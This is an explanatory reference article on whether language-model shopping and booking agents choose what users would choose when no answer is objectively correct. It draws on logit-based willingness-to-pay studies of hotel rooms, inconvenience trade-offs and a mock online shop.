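# Whether language models faithfully represent users' preferences when no correct answer exists

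## What would it mean to choose faithfully when no answer is correct?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue the text it is given. Companies now build assistants on these models that shop and book travel for users. Some of this work has right answers, such as whether a flight lands before noon, but much of it is a matter of taste. Several hotel rooms or routes through Portugal may be good, and the best one depends on the user. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists study whether the model picks what the user would have picked, and what else influences its choice.

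Ana needs a hotel room for one night. Room A overlooks the harbour, costs 180 euros and is non-refundable. Room B overlooks a street, costs 160 euros and can be cancelled until the day before. Ana likes waking up to a view of the water and her plans are firm, so she would probably choose A. Her brother, who often reschedules, would choose B. Neither would be making a mistake. A choice among acceptable options, where the best one depends on the chooser's tastes, is a *subjective choice*. Ana could also type a sentence or two to an assistant and have a language model, called an *agent* in this role, choose for her. What would have to be true of the agent's choice for it to count as hers?

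Developers usually measure a model by counting how many questions with known answers it gets right. Nobody can write an answer key for Ana's room. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of baby names. Parents increasingly ask language models for suggestions, yet no objective ranking of names by quality exists. Expert graders don't provide a key for business plans either, because someone still has to decide how to weigh a plan's novelty against the capital it needs. Blumer and colleagues instead study which conditions, such as the order of the options and the wording of the question, move a model from one viable option to another.

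*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) had several models choose between hotel rooms and compared the results with figures from a study of human guests. It used the human figures as a scale for interpreting the models' numbers, not as correct answers. That caution seems right, because a choice based on the average person's preferences can be wrong for many individuals. Suppose half of all guests would pay 150 euros extra for a harbour view and the other half would pay 10, so the average is 80. If the view costs 50 euros extra, an agent that uses the average buys it for everybody, and half the guests pay 40 euros more than the view is worth to them. If it costs 100, the agent turns it down for everybody, including the half who would have paid 150.

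So the evidence has to come from the user in question, and it comes in two forms. A *stated preference* is what a user says they want, in an instruction or a description. A *revealed preference* is what their actual choices imply they want. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey, draws nearly the same line between explicit and implicit preferences, and notes that explicit signals are often highly informative but sparse. Economists use the first term differently. For Small (2005), in *Fundamentals of Economic Demand Modeling*, stated-preference data are answers to hypothetical choices, and he calls it an open question how accurately such answers describe what people really do. (A model that picks between imaginary rooms is answering a hypothetical question too.)

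The two forms can conflict. Suppose Ana writes "keep it cheap" before every trip but has taken the more expensive room on each of the last five. A model could follow her instruction, since that is what she authorised and she may be trying to break a habit. Or it could follow her bookings, which show what "cheap" has meant to her in practice, perhaps only "not a suite". It isn't obvious which it should follow, and a more capable model wouldn't resolve the question.

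### Four tests

"Faithful" therefore covers several demands, and an experiment that checks one of them may provide little evidence about the others. The grouping into four tests below is this reference's own. The researchers whose work it covers use other names and divide some of the tests differently.

1. Match: the agent picks what the user would have picked.
2. Stated aim: the agent obeys what the user asked for.
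3. Irrelevance: the agent ignores features that the user does not care about, such as the order of the options.
4. Open choice: the agent notices when the user's preferences do not settle the matter.

To test for match, a researcher has to collect the person's own choices and compute the *match rate*, the share of those choices that the agent also makes. The stated-aim test needs only the instruction and the options. *Loyal Agents* (2026) puts the stated-aim standard in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's request. The prompt tells the model to select whatever best serves the user's stated goals, preferences and constraints, and not to optimise for the interests of whoever supplied the information.

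Irrelevance is the easiest to check, because the researcher only needs to know what the user is indifferent to. The researcher swaps the two rooms on the page and looks for an *order effect*, a change in the choice that comes only from where an option appears. An open choice, here called an *indeterminate choice*, is one that the user's known preferences do not settle. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an agent that misses such cases may take actions the user never authorised.

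An agent can easily pass one test and fail another. Suppose Ana asks for "the cheapest room I can cancel" and the agent books B. It has followed her stated aim but hasn't made the choice she would have made. If she had looked at both rooms herself, she would have paid 20 euros more for A, the harbour room, and accepted the risk of not being able to cancel. An agent that always books the first room listed would match her choice when A is at the top, but only by luck, since it would book B if the rooms were swapped. An agent that always books the cheapest room makes the same choice whatever the order, but ignores Ana entirely. Finally, suppose she asks only for "somewhere under 200 euros" and both rooms qualify. An agent that books B and reports that B best fits her preferences has done what she asked, but has also credited her with a preference she never expressed.

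### Putting a number on taste

One booking cannot separate luck from agreement. To compare an agent with a user over many choices, researchers need a compact description of what each of them trades for what, and most borrow it from the economics of transport, where analysts wanted to know why people take the bus or the car. The idea is *random utility*. Utility is a number that stands for how much a chooser likes an option, and the model builds it from the option's features:

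utility = (weight × feature) + (weight × feature) + … + noise

The chooser takes the option with the highest utility. Write V for the utility without the noise. If the noise is independent across options and follows a particular distribution (the extreme-value or Gumbel distribution), the chance of choosing A over B comes out as the *logit* formula, here in the form for two options:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B)))

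When the two V's are equal, the chance of choosing A is one half. As A's V rises above the other, that chance increases towards one, steeply at first and then more slowly. With a *logit model*, the analyst works backwards from many observed choices, searching for the weights that would have made them most probable.

In this invented example, a harbour view adds 1.6 to Ana's utility, free cancellation adds 0.6, and each euro subtracts 0.02. Room A scores 1.6 − 3.6 = −2.0 and room B scores 0.6 − 3.2 = −2.6. The difference is 0.6, so the formula gives a 65% chance that she takes A. Her brother has the same price weight, but the view adds only 0.4 to his utility and free cancellation adds 1.2. His difference is −1.2, which gives a 23% chance that he takes A.

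The weights have no natural unit, so analysts convert them into money. *Willingness to pay* is the extra price at which a chooser is indifferent between having a feature and not having it. In a model like this one, it equals the feature's weight divided by the absolute value of the price weight, which is normally negative. Ana's willingness to pay is 1.6 / 0.02 = 80 euros for the view and 0.6 / 0.02 = 30 euros for the right to cancel. She should therefore be indifferent when A costs 50 euros more than B, and at 210 euros for A and 160 for B the formula does give exactly 50%.

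The same arithmetic can express an order effect in euros. An analyst can add "appears first" to the list of features, and its weight will be zero for a chooser who doesn't care about position. If an agent's choices give that feature a weight of 0.4 and each euro of price a weight of −0.02, being listed first offsets 20 euros of a room's price, which is the full price difference between Ana's two rooms.

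Willingness to pay does not measure how consistently someone chooses. If all of Ana's weights double, she will still pay 80 euros for the view, but she will now choose A 77% of the time, because the noise is smaller relative to her weights. Small explains, for the closely related probit model, that we cannot separate the spread of the noise from the scale of utility using choices alone. An agent can make the same trade-offs as its user but choose much more or less consistently.

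How to read a match rate depends on what the noise represents, which is an old disagreement. The economist Daniel McFadden grounded the logit model in a theory of choice, and the background paper on his 2000 award on the Nobel Prize (2018) site contrasts his reading with the psychologists'. The psychologists saw individual choice as intrinsically probabilistic, while McFadden treated each person's choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst cannot observe. If Ana avoids streets with trams and the agent's data leave trams out, better data would bring the agent closer to her. But if she simply wavers, and would take A on 65 of 100 identical evenings, no data will remove that randomness. An agent that always books A then matches her 65% of the time, the highest possible rate, while an agent that reproduces her wavering by booking A on a random 65% of evenings matches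 her only about 54% of the time. A match rate well below 100% may therefore not be due to any flaw in the agent or its data, and the agent with the higher rate may not be the one that behaves more like her.

The money figures are also less certain than they look. Carson and Czajkowski show in *A New Baseline Model for Estimating Willingness to Pay* that the correctly calculated standard error of this ratio is always infinite, because the price weight in the denominator is itself an estimate and can land arbitrarily close to zero. Willingness-to-pay figures are therefore least reliable where price barely affected the choices.

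A model's answers may not fit a utility function at all. Some systems ask a language model how much a person would pay for an item, then build a utility function from its replies. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such replies are consistent with one another in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. If a model estimates that a person would pay 80 euros for one item and 50 for another, it should also estimate that 30 euros would make the person indifferent to exchanging them. The judgments violated this kind of consistency enough for Ford and colleagues to suggest that no single utility function can summarise them faithfully.

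### What the agent has to go on

Even a perfectly consistent agent would have only Ana's message and perhaps some records, not her weights. Economists study such delegation as the *principal-agent problem*, in which a principal hands a decision to an agent whose objectives may differ, and cannot fully observe what the agent does or knows. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, apply it to people who delegate purchases to language models. In their setting the agent lacks information too, because the model never directly observes the user's true preferences. It works from a proxy inferred from the prompt, the earlier conversation, past behaviour and any available demographic information.

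The agent in the textbook is often a manager or a contractor with interests of their own. The same problem can arise with a language model even if it doesn't want anything. Developers' design choices shape its behaviour, and it will have a *default preference*, a tendency to pick some kinds of option over others even when the prompt contains nothing about the user. Missing information and a default preference can lead to the same bad booking, but they need different remedies. If the agent booked the street room because it couldn't tell that Ana likes harbours, one more sentence from her would have fixed the problem. That sentence may have very little effect if the agent leans towards refundable rooms whatever the user writes.

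The experiments often use two ways of enriching the proxy. The first is a *persona*, a short description of a person in the prompt, such as "a retired teacher who travels by train and sleeps badly". Here the persona usually describes the user the model is choosing for, though some researchers have the model play that person instead.

*Past-choice examples* are the user's earlier decisions, included in the prompt so that the model can continue the pattern. Researchers call this in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so the examples have to be in the prompt each time.

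### When the user has no settled preference either

All of this assumes that the user has a definite preference for the proxy to approximate, but half a century of psychology research suggests that people often don't. In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic reviews a long series of experiments and concludes that people frequently form their preferences while answering the question, instead of recalling ones they already had.

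The best-known evidence comes from the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, where Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, so this choice also had no correct answer. The gamblers split about evenly when choosing between them. When they then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot above it.

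Random wavering would not produce such a lopsided pattern. Slovic attributes it to the form of the question, which changes what people attend to. When people set a price, they focus on the amounts of money, starting from the 79 chips and adjusting down too little. They give more weight to the chance of winning when they choose between the bets. The effect also appears well outside gambling. In a problem about two road-safety programmes, 67% of respondents chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied the same choice.

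The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments around thirteen possible flaws in the psychologists' work, with the declared aim of discrediting it for economic purposes, but they still found the reversals. Later studies eliminated them in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic associates the constructive view with options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. So the worry should be smaller for someone who books the same business hotel every week than for someone planning a honeymoon, who might want help more.

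A person's choice can also depend on which options are offered. The preface to *The Construction of Preference* (2006), a book edited by Lichtenstein and Slovic, describes shoppers who might prefer a small television to a medium one, until a large one is added and many of them switch to the medium. The basic logit model cannot represent this switch, because its assumptions imply that a new option leaves the odds between the old ones unchanged. This is a problem for an agent that draws up the shortlist itself, as agents often do, because what Ana "would have picked" can depend on which rooms the agent included.

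This complicates the match test most. Ana may prefer one room when she chooses between two and the other when she names her top price for each, so a researcher who reports a match rate has to say which of these preferences the agent was compared with. The match test can also conflict with the irrelevance test, since Reusens and colleagues note in the hotel study that humans, too, tend to favour whatever comes first. If Ana would have taken room A only because it was listed first, an agent that matches her choice exactly also reproduces her order effect. It seems more sensible to ask the agent for the choice she would make in either order, and to count the case as open if there is no such choice.

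An assistant could also ask Ana what a harbour view is worth to her. But Slovic cites an argument he made with Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein that people who design surveys on the value of nature work more like architects than like archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. The same would be true of the assistant. Ana may never have had a figure in mind before being asked, and the casino results suggest that she would lean on whatever amount of money was already on the screen.

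## What does a model do when it books a hotel room for someone?

People give unreliable numbers when asked directly what a view is worth, and there is little reason to expect more reliable ones from a language model. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens and colleagues instead gave models pairs of hotel rooms, had them pick one from each pair for a user, and fitted a logit model to the picks to estimate what each feature was worth in Hong Kong dollars (HK$1 is about US$0.13).

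They took the features from a survey of human guests. Masiero, Heo and Pan (2015), in *Determining guests' willingness to pay for hotel room attributes*, had used the same method on people staying at one hotel in Hong Kong. Masiero, Pan and Heo (2016), in *Asymmetric preference in hotel room choice and implications on revenue management*, describe the fieldwork. Between March and May 2014, student assistants approached guests in the lobby, and 808 of them took part. Each guest saw six pairs of imaginary rooms in that same hotel and chose one room from each pair. The rooms varied in seven attributes:

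- the view (city or harbour)
- the floor (10th, 18th or 26th)
- access to the hotel's club
- a free minibar, with or without wine and beer
- a smartphone with free calls and data
- a refund for cancelling up to 24 hours ahead
- the price per night, from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 in steps of 400

In one pair, both rooms had the better minibar. Room A was on the 10th floor with a city view and cost a refundable HK$1,600. Room B was on the 26th floor with a harbour view, included club access and the smartphone, and cost a non-refundable HK$2,400.

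Reusens and colleagues built 240 dilemmas of this kind and described each room in sentences, as a travel assistant might receive it. They gave the club the longest description, mentioning breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. They then ran all the dilemmas again with the contents of the two rooms swapped.

The study reports on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Google Gemini Pro model, which was Gemini 3 Pro in an early version of the paper and Gemini 3.1 Pro in a revised one. All of these models now have successors, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024.

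The researchers also tried smaller models but dropped them because they tended to choose whichever room was listed first, whatever it offered. A logit model can't estimate a trade-off from such choices, because if neither the view nor the price affects the booking, both weights are zero and their ratio is meaningless. Among the remaining models, Llama scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.80 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.90 on a scale of how well the room's features explain the choices, where 0 means they don't help predict them at all.

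### From weights to Hong Kong dollars

Each fitted weight is for a change of one standard deviation (a measure of an attribute's typical distance from its average), so it needs converting to a weight per dollar or per club pass. The standard deviation is HK$565.7 for five equally common prices between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200, and 0.5 for a feature that half the rooms have.

GPT-4o's weight for club access is 3.72 and its weight for price is −3.12. Having the club therefore adds 3.72 / 0.5 = 7.44 to a room's utility, and each dollar of price takes away 3.12 / 565.7 = 0.0055. The value of the club is the first number divided by the second:

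3.72 × 565.7 / (3.12 × 0.5) ≈ HK$1,349

The human guests valued it at HK$437. These are the values for all the features when the prompt contained nothing about the user, in Hong Kong dollars per night and with the rooms in their original order:

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 241 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 18 | 22 |
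| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 721 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 68 | 226 |
| Smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 12 | 164 |
| Right to cancel | 1,616 | 712 | 378 | 122 |

All three models tend to favour better features and lower prices, which makes basic economic sense. But compared with the guests, they all put too little weight on the view and the floor and too much on the club and the right to cancel. Llama's value for the right to cancel is 13 times the guests'.

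Such differences sometimes have no effect on which room should be booked. In the pair described above, room B costs HK$800 more. Its extras, minus the lost refund, are worth about HK$1,600 at the guests' values, HK$2,190 at Llama's, HK$1,300 at GPT-4o's and HK$880 at Gemini 3 Pro's. All four totals exceed the extra HK$800, so everyone should book B, and a researcher who only counted matches on this pair would have found perfect agreement.

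The hotel's real prices give a very different result. Revenue Hub's *PolyU Study Finds Room Attribute Preferences Key to Hotel Profit Maximisation*, a summary of the guest survey on a trade site, reports that the hotel charged HK$400 extra for a harbour view, 980 for club access and 960 for a refundable booking. At those prices a chooser with the average guest's values would buy only the view. With Llama's values it would buy all three, with GPT-4o's only the club, and with Gemini 3 Pro's none of them. (The comparison is rough for the club, since the real surcharge covered some facilities that the imaginary rooms left out.)

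The models also differ in how consistently they apply their values. Suppose two rooms are identical except that one costs HK$400 more, so nobody should want it. The weights from the swapped run imply that, leaving aside any effect of position, Llama would still choose the more expensive room about one time in four, GPT-4o about one time in 13, and Gemini 3 Pro almost never. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro put nearly the same value on the view in that run, HK$365 and HK$381, but an assistant built on GPT-4o would make many more bookings that no sensible preference could explain.

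### Why the guests are only a yardstick

There are several reasons not to read the last column of the table as the right answers. The guests answered in 2014. Reusens and colleagues adjusted for inflation, which raises the figure for the view from HK$771 to HK$909 and the figure for the club from HK$437 to HK$515 without changing the overall picture. But the adjustment doesn't account for other changes. A loaned phone with free data, for example, was worth more to a traveller then than it is now.

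The sample was also unusual. These people had already chosen a four-star hotel and were paying HK$2,434 a night on average, and 38% of them had a household income of at least US$9,000 a month. The published accounts of their answers don't even agree on everything. A summary by PolyU, the Hong Kong university where Masiero worked, puts the smartphone at HK$60, while Revenue Hub gives 160. (The first is probably a slip.)

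Guests' preferences also varied a lot around the average. The average value of the club was HK$437, yet 28% of the guests in the later analysis were staying in a room with club access, for which the hotel charged HK$980.

A guest's valuation depended on the room they already had. In the 2016 paper, Masiero and colleagues re-analysed the answers of the 651 guests who had fully described their current room, and gave separate weights to gains and losses. Guests with a city view would pay HK$291 to move to a harbour view, while guests who already had the harbour view would want HK$1,336 to give it up. For the club, the two figures were HK$290 and HK$594. So the value of a harbour view to Ana depends on which room she had last time, and HK$771 may not be right in either case. A model with no information about the user has no current room to use as a reference point.

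The early version of the hotel study nevertheless scores the models by how far they are from the guests' figures and calls the score human-likeness. The revised version calls those figures a human reference, which is easier to defend.

### Three bookings from the past

An assistant will usually know something about its user. Reusens and colleagues first added one or three examples of the user's past choices to the prompt. In some versions the user had always taken the cheaper room, in others the more expensive one, and in others a mix.

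Three expensive choices multiplied the value of club access by 6.4 for Llama, to roughly HK$12,000 a night; by 8.5 for GPT-4o, to roughly HK$11,500; and by 10.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, to roughly HK$7,500. Llama's value for the view rose almost 26-fold.

Examples of a user choosing the cheaper room three times had the opposite effect and brought the models closer to the human guests than any other prompt in the study. But the models' values started out above the guests' overall, as Reusens and colleagues point out, so anything that lowered them was likely to bring them closer. A user who has taken the cheaper room three times in a row also probably cares less about extras than the average guest does, so an agent that ends up at the average has arguably missed that user's preference.

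Some values turned negative. After three cheap examples, Gemini 3 Pro's choices implied that it would pay to avoid the free smartphone, and after a single clear-cut one, Llama's implied the same about a higher floor and a better minibar. It's hard to imagine a traveller with these tastes. More likely, price decided nearly everything, and the other weights were so close to zero that they could easily come out slightly positive or negative.

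### A student and a business traveller

The researchers also tried two personas. One was a student who wants to travel the world "as budget-friendly as possible". The other was a business traveller whose company pays for everything and wants the stay to be as comfortable as possible. The value of club access shows how far the personas moved the models (for the guests, the leisure and business travellers in the survey stand in for the two personas):

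| Club access, HK$ per night | No user information | Student | Business traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,874 | −190 | 9,746 |
| GPT-4o | 1,349 | 160 | 12,730 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 721 | no estimate | 14,162 |
| Human guests | 437 | 411 | 513 |

Gemini has no student figure because it took the cheapest room every time. When the cheaper room is always chosen, a larger price weight always fits slightly better, so the estimate never settles on a finite value. Reusens and colleagues didn't need a logit model to describe this behaviour, since price alone predicts it perfectly. Llama and GPT-4o took the cheapest room in more than 95% of the dilemmas.

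The business persona had the opposite effect. In the revised version of the study, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's value for club access, which includes breakfast and cocktails, to HK$92,562 (about US$12,000) a night.

### When price stops counting

No model in the experiment ever agreed to pay anything like that. The most expensive room cost HK$3,200 and the cheapest HK$1,600, so choosing one room over the other could never cost more than HK$1,600 extra. Any value above that is an extrapolation from the fitted weights. (Two of Llama's values are slightly above it even with no user information.)

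The extrapolation goes wrong because the ratio has the price weight as its denominator, a weakness that Carson and Czajkowski found. In GPT-4o's figures, the club contributes 7.44 to utility and the price weight is 0.0055 per dollar, so the club is worth about HK$1,349. If the contribution stays the same but the price weight falls to a tenth of that, the club is worth HK$13,490, and at a hundredth it is worth HK$134,900. At zero the value is undefined. If the weight falls just below zero, so that a higher price makes a room slightly more attractive, the value becomes a huge negative number. The chooser's behaviour barely changes over these last few steps, because it ignores the price in all of them.

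So the HK$92,562 figure mostly reflects how little price affected Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices. The largest price difference in the experiment carried less than 2% of the weight of club access. The large gap between this figure and Gemini 3 Pro's HK$14,162 may only reflect a drop in the weight on price from small to very small.

Under the business persona, all three models gave less weight to price and also valued the club more highly relative to the right to cancel. The lower price weight can't explain the second change, because dividing the value of one feature by the value of another cancels the price weight. The ratio of the club's value to that of the right to cancel rose from 1.9 with no user information to 11.9 under the business persona for GPT-4o, from 1.2 to 2.7 for Llama, and from 1.9 to 7.3 for Gemini 3 Pro.

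### Is it caricature or obedience?

The models may simply have been following instructions, even though these results look like caricatures of a student and an executive. Both personas contain an instruction as well as a description. If a company pays for everything and wants its employee to be comfortable, a model that ignores the price is doing what the company asked. The shift towards the club also fits this explanation, since breakfast and cocktails add much more to a guest's comfort than a refund policy does.

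The student's case is similar. "As budget-friendly as possible" literally means the cheapest room. Reusens and colleagues object that even a traveller on a budget may want some comfort when the price difference is small, and that a refundable booking can save money later. That's true of many students, but the experiment could not have detected it, because rooms that differed in price differed by at least HK$400 (US$52), a quarter of the price of the cheapest room. A student who would spend HK$50 on a hotel breakfast might still have taken the cheaper room every time. We don't know whether Gemini 3 Pro would spend the HK$50.

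The comparison with human guests is also inconclusive. Business guests in the survey valued features about 25% more than leisure guests did, while the models' values for the club rose five- to twentyfold under the business persona. But the surveyed business guests weren't told that their company would pay for everything, and leisure guests at a four-star hotel don't represent backpackers well.

But obedience to the prompt doesn't explain all of Llama's choices. Under the student persona, Llama's value for club access was −190, which was statistically significant. Taken literally, this means Llama would choose a room with club access, which includes free breakfast, only if it cost less than the same room without it. The prompt contains no such instruction. Perhaps the model treated club access as a sign of an extravagant room, regardless of the price.

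The combined prompts also gave odd results. Adding three cheap past choices to the student persona made Llama's choices less stingy. Its value for the club rose from −190 to 181 and for the view from −22 to 582, while its value for the right to cancel fell from 414 to 164, much closer to the leisure guests' 115. Nobody has explained why more evidence of thrift would have this effect. GPT-4o's results did not improve in the same way, and its values for a higher floor and a better minibar were negative. With the business persona and three expensive choices, Gemini 3 Pro's price weight came out positive, so Reusens and colleagues reported no values for it. The company in the prompt had asked for comfort, but nobody benefits from paying more for the same comfort. The model seems instead to have copied the pattern in the examples, taking the expensive room because the user always had.

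A cleaner test would separate the description of the user from the instruction. If the prompt said only "the user is a student" and Gemini still chose the cheapest room every time, stereotyping would be the better explanation. Reusens and colleagues leave more nuanced personas to future work.

### How much the set-up moves the figures

Swapping the two rooms should not affect the values, but it changed several of them a lot. GPT-4o's value for the view rose from HK$116 to HK$365, while Llama's fell from HK$511 to HK$193, no longer enough to cover the hotel's real surcharge. The values for club access changed by only 9 to 18%, so the finding that the models overvalue the club still holds.

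Gemini 3 Pro valued the smartphone at only HK$12 in the first run but at HK$160 in the swapped run, almost exactly the value the guests gave in 2014. This weakens one of the study's explanations. The researchers suggest that the low value may reflect how little travellers now care about a loaned phone, since the model's training data run to January 2025, over a year later than those of the other two models.

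Dividing the logit model's constant for the second room by the price weight expresses this order effect in money. In the swapped run, the bias towards the first room is about HK$660 for Llama and about HK$110 for Gemini 3 Pro, while GPT-4o has a bias of about HK$130 towards the second. The hotel guests showed no clear sign of such a bias, as their constant was statistically indistinguishable from zero in the 2016 analysis by Masiero and colleagues.

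Giving prices in US dollars did less harm. The values were broadly similar after conversion, although GPT-4o's value for the club became more extreme and Llama preferred lower floors in one run.

The length of a description mattered much more. When the researchers cut the mention of breakfast and cocktails and left only club access, Llama's value for the club fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. When they lengthened the description of the view in the revised version, its value rose two- to fourfold. The shorter club description does leave out real information, since a club with breakfast is worth more than one that might offer nothing, but a longer description doesn't make the harbour view any better. This also weakens the comparison with the human guests, who were in the hotel and could find out about the club for themselves. Part of the high value the models placed on the club may come from how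 the researchers described it.

Since no wording is neutral, one remedy is to estimate the values under many wordings and report the range. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) does this for formatting. It applies six small edits to a prompt's layout in all 64 combinations and calculates a separate willingness to pay for each, including the dollars per hour that a model will pay for a shorter flight. A range would have been useful for the hotel rooms, where a single value, such as the HK$116 that GPT-4o would pay for a view, depended heavily on which room came first.

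### The price of an hour's wait

Other researchers have put money values on models' choices, with mixed conclusions. ARF, an advertising-research organisation, summarises a working paper that put similar survey questions about products to language models and to people. The models often approximated people's willingness to pay surprisingly well, especially after extra training on earlier survey data. But this was market research, which aims to predict what a group of customers will pay, and a model that does this well can still book the wrong room for Ana.

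A closer relative of the hotel study comes from the same group at the University of Antwerp. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, looked at the opposite trade, in which the user gives up comfort and receives money. They told each model that it was an assistant whose user relied on it for all decisions, and offered a sum for some inconvenience, such as waiting longer for an appointment. The model answered yes or no. They repeated every offer five times, because models answer with some randomness, and defined the price of an inconvenience as the sum at which the model accepted half the time. Newer models have since replaced all six that they tested, but their prices in euros show how wide the disagreement was:

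| Model | 60-minute wait | 5 km walk | Food 60 minutes late | Electric shock at 50% of pain tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 2.57 | 2.15 | 1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 1.64 | 4.19 | 1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.82 | 4.03 | 5.93 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 22.25 | 23.18 | 148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 2.84 | under 0.10 | over 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 8.57 | 52.47 | 4.77 |

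Cedro and colleagues had no human figures to compare these with, but some of the answers look odd even without a comparison. Llama and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted waits of up to five hours for about one euro. Most of the models often turned down a reward for waiting zero minutes, and when the researchers asked why, they tended to reply that the offer was suspicious. People do this too. DeepSeek was more likely to refuse when the reward was exactly 10, 100 or 1,000 euros than when it was slightly off those figures.

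Both Antwerp studies tested Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Llama gave up the user's comfort for less money than GPT-4o did in all four scenarios. But in the hotel study, with no user information, it paid more than GPT-4o for five of the six features. Llama sold comfort at a low price and bought it at a high one, whereas the human guests wanted far more money to give up a harbour view than they would pay to get one. The two studies involve different goods, so this isn't a strict comparison, but the results count against the idea that a model has one general attitude to money that a developer could measure once and correct.

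Wording mattered as well. When the user asked for help in the first person ("can you help me make this decision?"), GPT-4o's price for an hour's wait fell from €5.32 to €2.49, while DeepSeek's rose from €1.82 to €4.41. Mentioning the user's gender changed the price for every model except Llama, but "male" and "female" had nearly the same effect for most of them, which suggests that mentioning gender at all caused the change. The language of the prompt mattered most. Llama accepted €0.96 in English but refused anything under €1,000 in Chinese, and Claude's price nearly tripled in Dutch. Cedro and colleagues say that differences in the cost of living don't explain this pattern.

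Asking the models to reason before answering removed many of the refusals of free money and made the odd behaviour at round sums much rarer. It also lowered the price of an hour's wait for all six models, from €7.95 to €0.55 in Mixtral's case, and blurred the line between accepted and rejected offers. Many newer models reason by default, so they may be less prone to these oddities. It is unknown whether they would also accept less money for the user's time, and these results don't show which of Mixtral's two prices is closer to what the user would have wanted.

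## What do models choose when they know nothing about the user?

Suppose Ana types only "buy me a stapler", without giving a budget, colour or brand. The agent doesn't know her preferences, so the model's default preference decides which stapler goes in the basket. The hotel experiments showed one such default, as all three models put a high value on club access before the prompt contained anything about the user. But each of those prompts described only two rooms, while a shop's results page lists more products, along with ratings, badges and an order that the shop chose.

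### Eight products on a page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES to find out what agents buy from such a page. It sells eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, with eight real Amazon listings of each. The results page shows all eight listings for a product in two rows of four. The agent receives a screenshot and puts one product in the cart, without scrolling or opening product pages. In the prompt, the researchers tell the agent that the shopper has no particular requirements and instruct it to "use your best judgment about what would work well for a typical person".

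The main results are for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers did not use the extended built-in reasoning that some models offer, but the prompt asked each model to explain its reasoning in writing before choosing.

In the first experiment, the researchers changed only the positions of the eight products, shuffling them 1,000 times per category. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. The models had the same watches and instruction, so they can't all be right about what the typical person would choose.

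The shares also show how much each model's choices varied. A model that ignored position and answered without randomness would have picked the same watch in all 1,000 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 picked a watch other than its most common choice in more than half of the runs, and only the shuffled positions and the randomness in its answers could have caused this. Neither has anything to do with what suits a typical person. Some brands, such as Amazon Basics and Arrow among the staplers, never sold, which would affect the whole market if most shoppers used the same agent.

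### Missing the better deal

Perhaps the models disagreed because "a typical person" is vague. The researchers removed that excuse in a second experiment by making all eight listings identical, except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. No taste could justify taking any of the other seven. This is how often each model did so:

| Model | One item 1% cheaper | One item 10% cheaper | One item rated 0.1 stars higher |
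|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models missed fewer discounts, but they didn't always improve. Claude Sonnet 4 overlooked the better rating about four times as often as the previous version. Real pages are also harder than tests with a single discount. When all eight prices varied at random by around 30 cents, Claude Sonnet 4 missed the cheapest item 8.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 12.6%.

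Allouah and colleagues read the models' explanations for these failures. Sometimes a model had treated all eight products as identical, or had identified the best one but chosen another without giving a reason. Sometimes it dismissed the lower price as a display error and preferred the "standard" price. Models in *Cash or Comfort?* similarly turned down free money because the offer looked suspicious.

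### What a place in the top row is worth

Most real choices involve trade-offs, so the researchers also estimated how much each feature of the page affected the models' choices. They created 500 versions of the page for each category, randomly varying the products' order, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges. The badges were "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (an endorsement by the shop) and a warning that only a few were left. Because the badges were assigned at random, a badge's effect on sales can't be explained by better products being more likely to receive it.

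They then fitted a logit model. With eight options, the chance of choosing product j is

P(j) = exp(V_j) / (exp(V_1) + exp(V_2) + … + exp(V_8))

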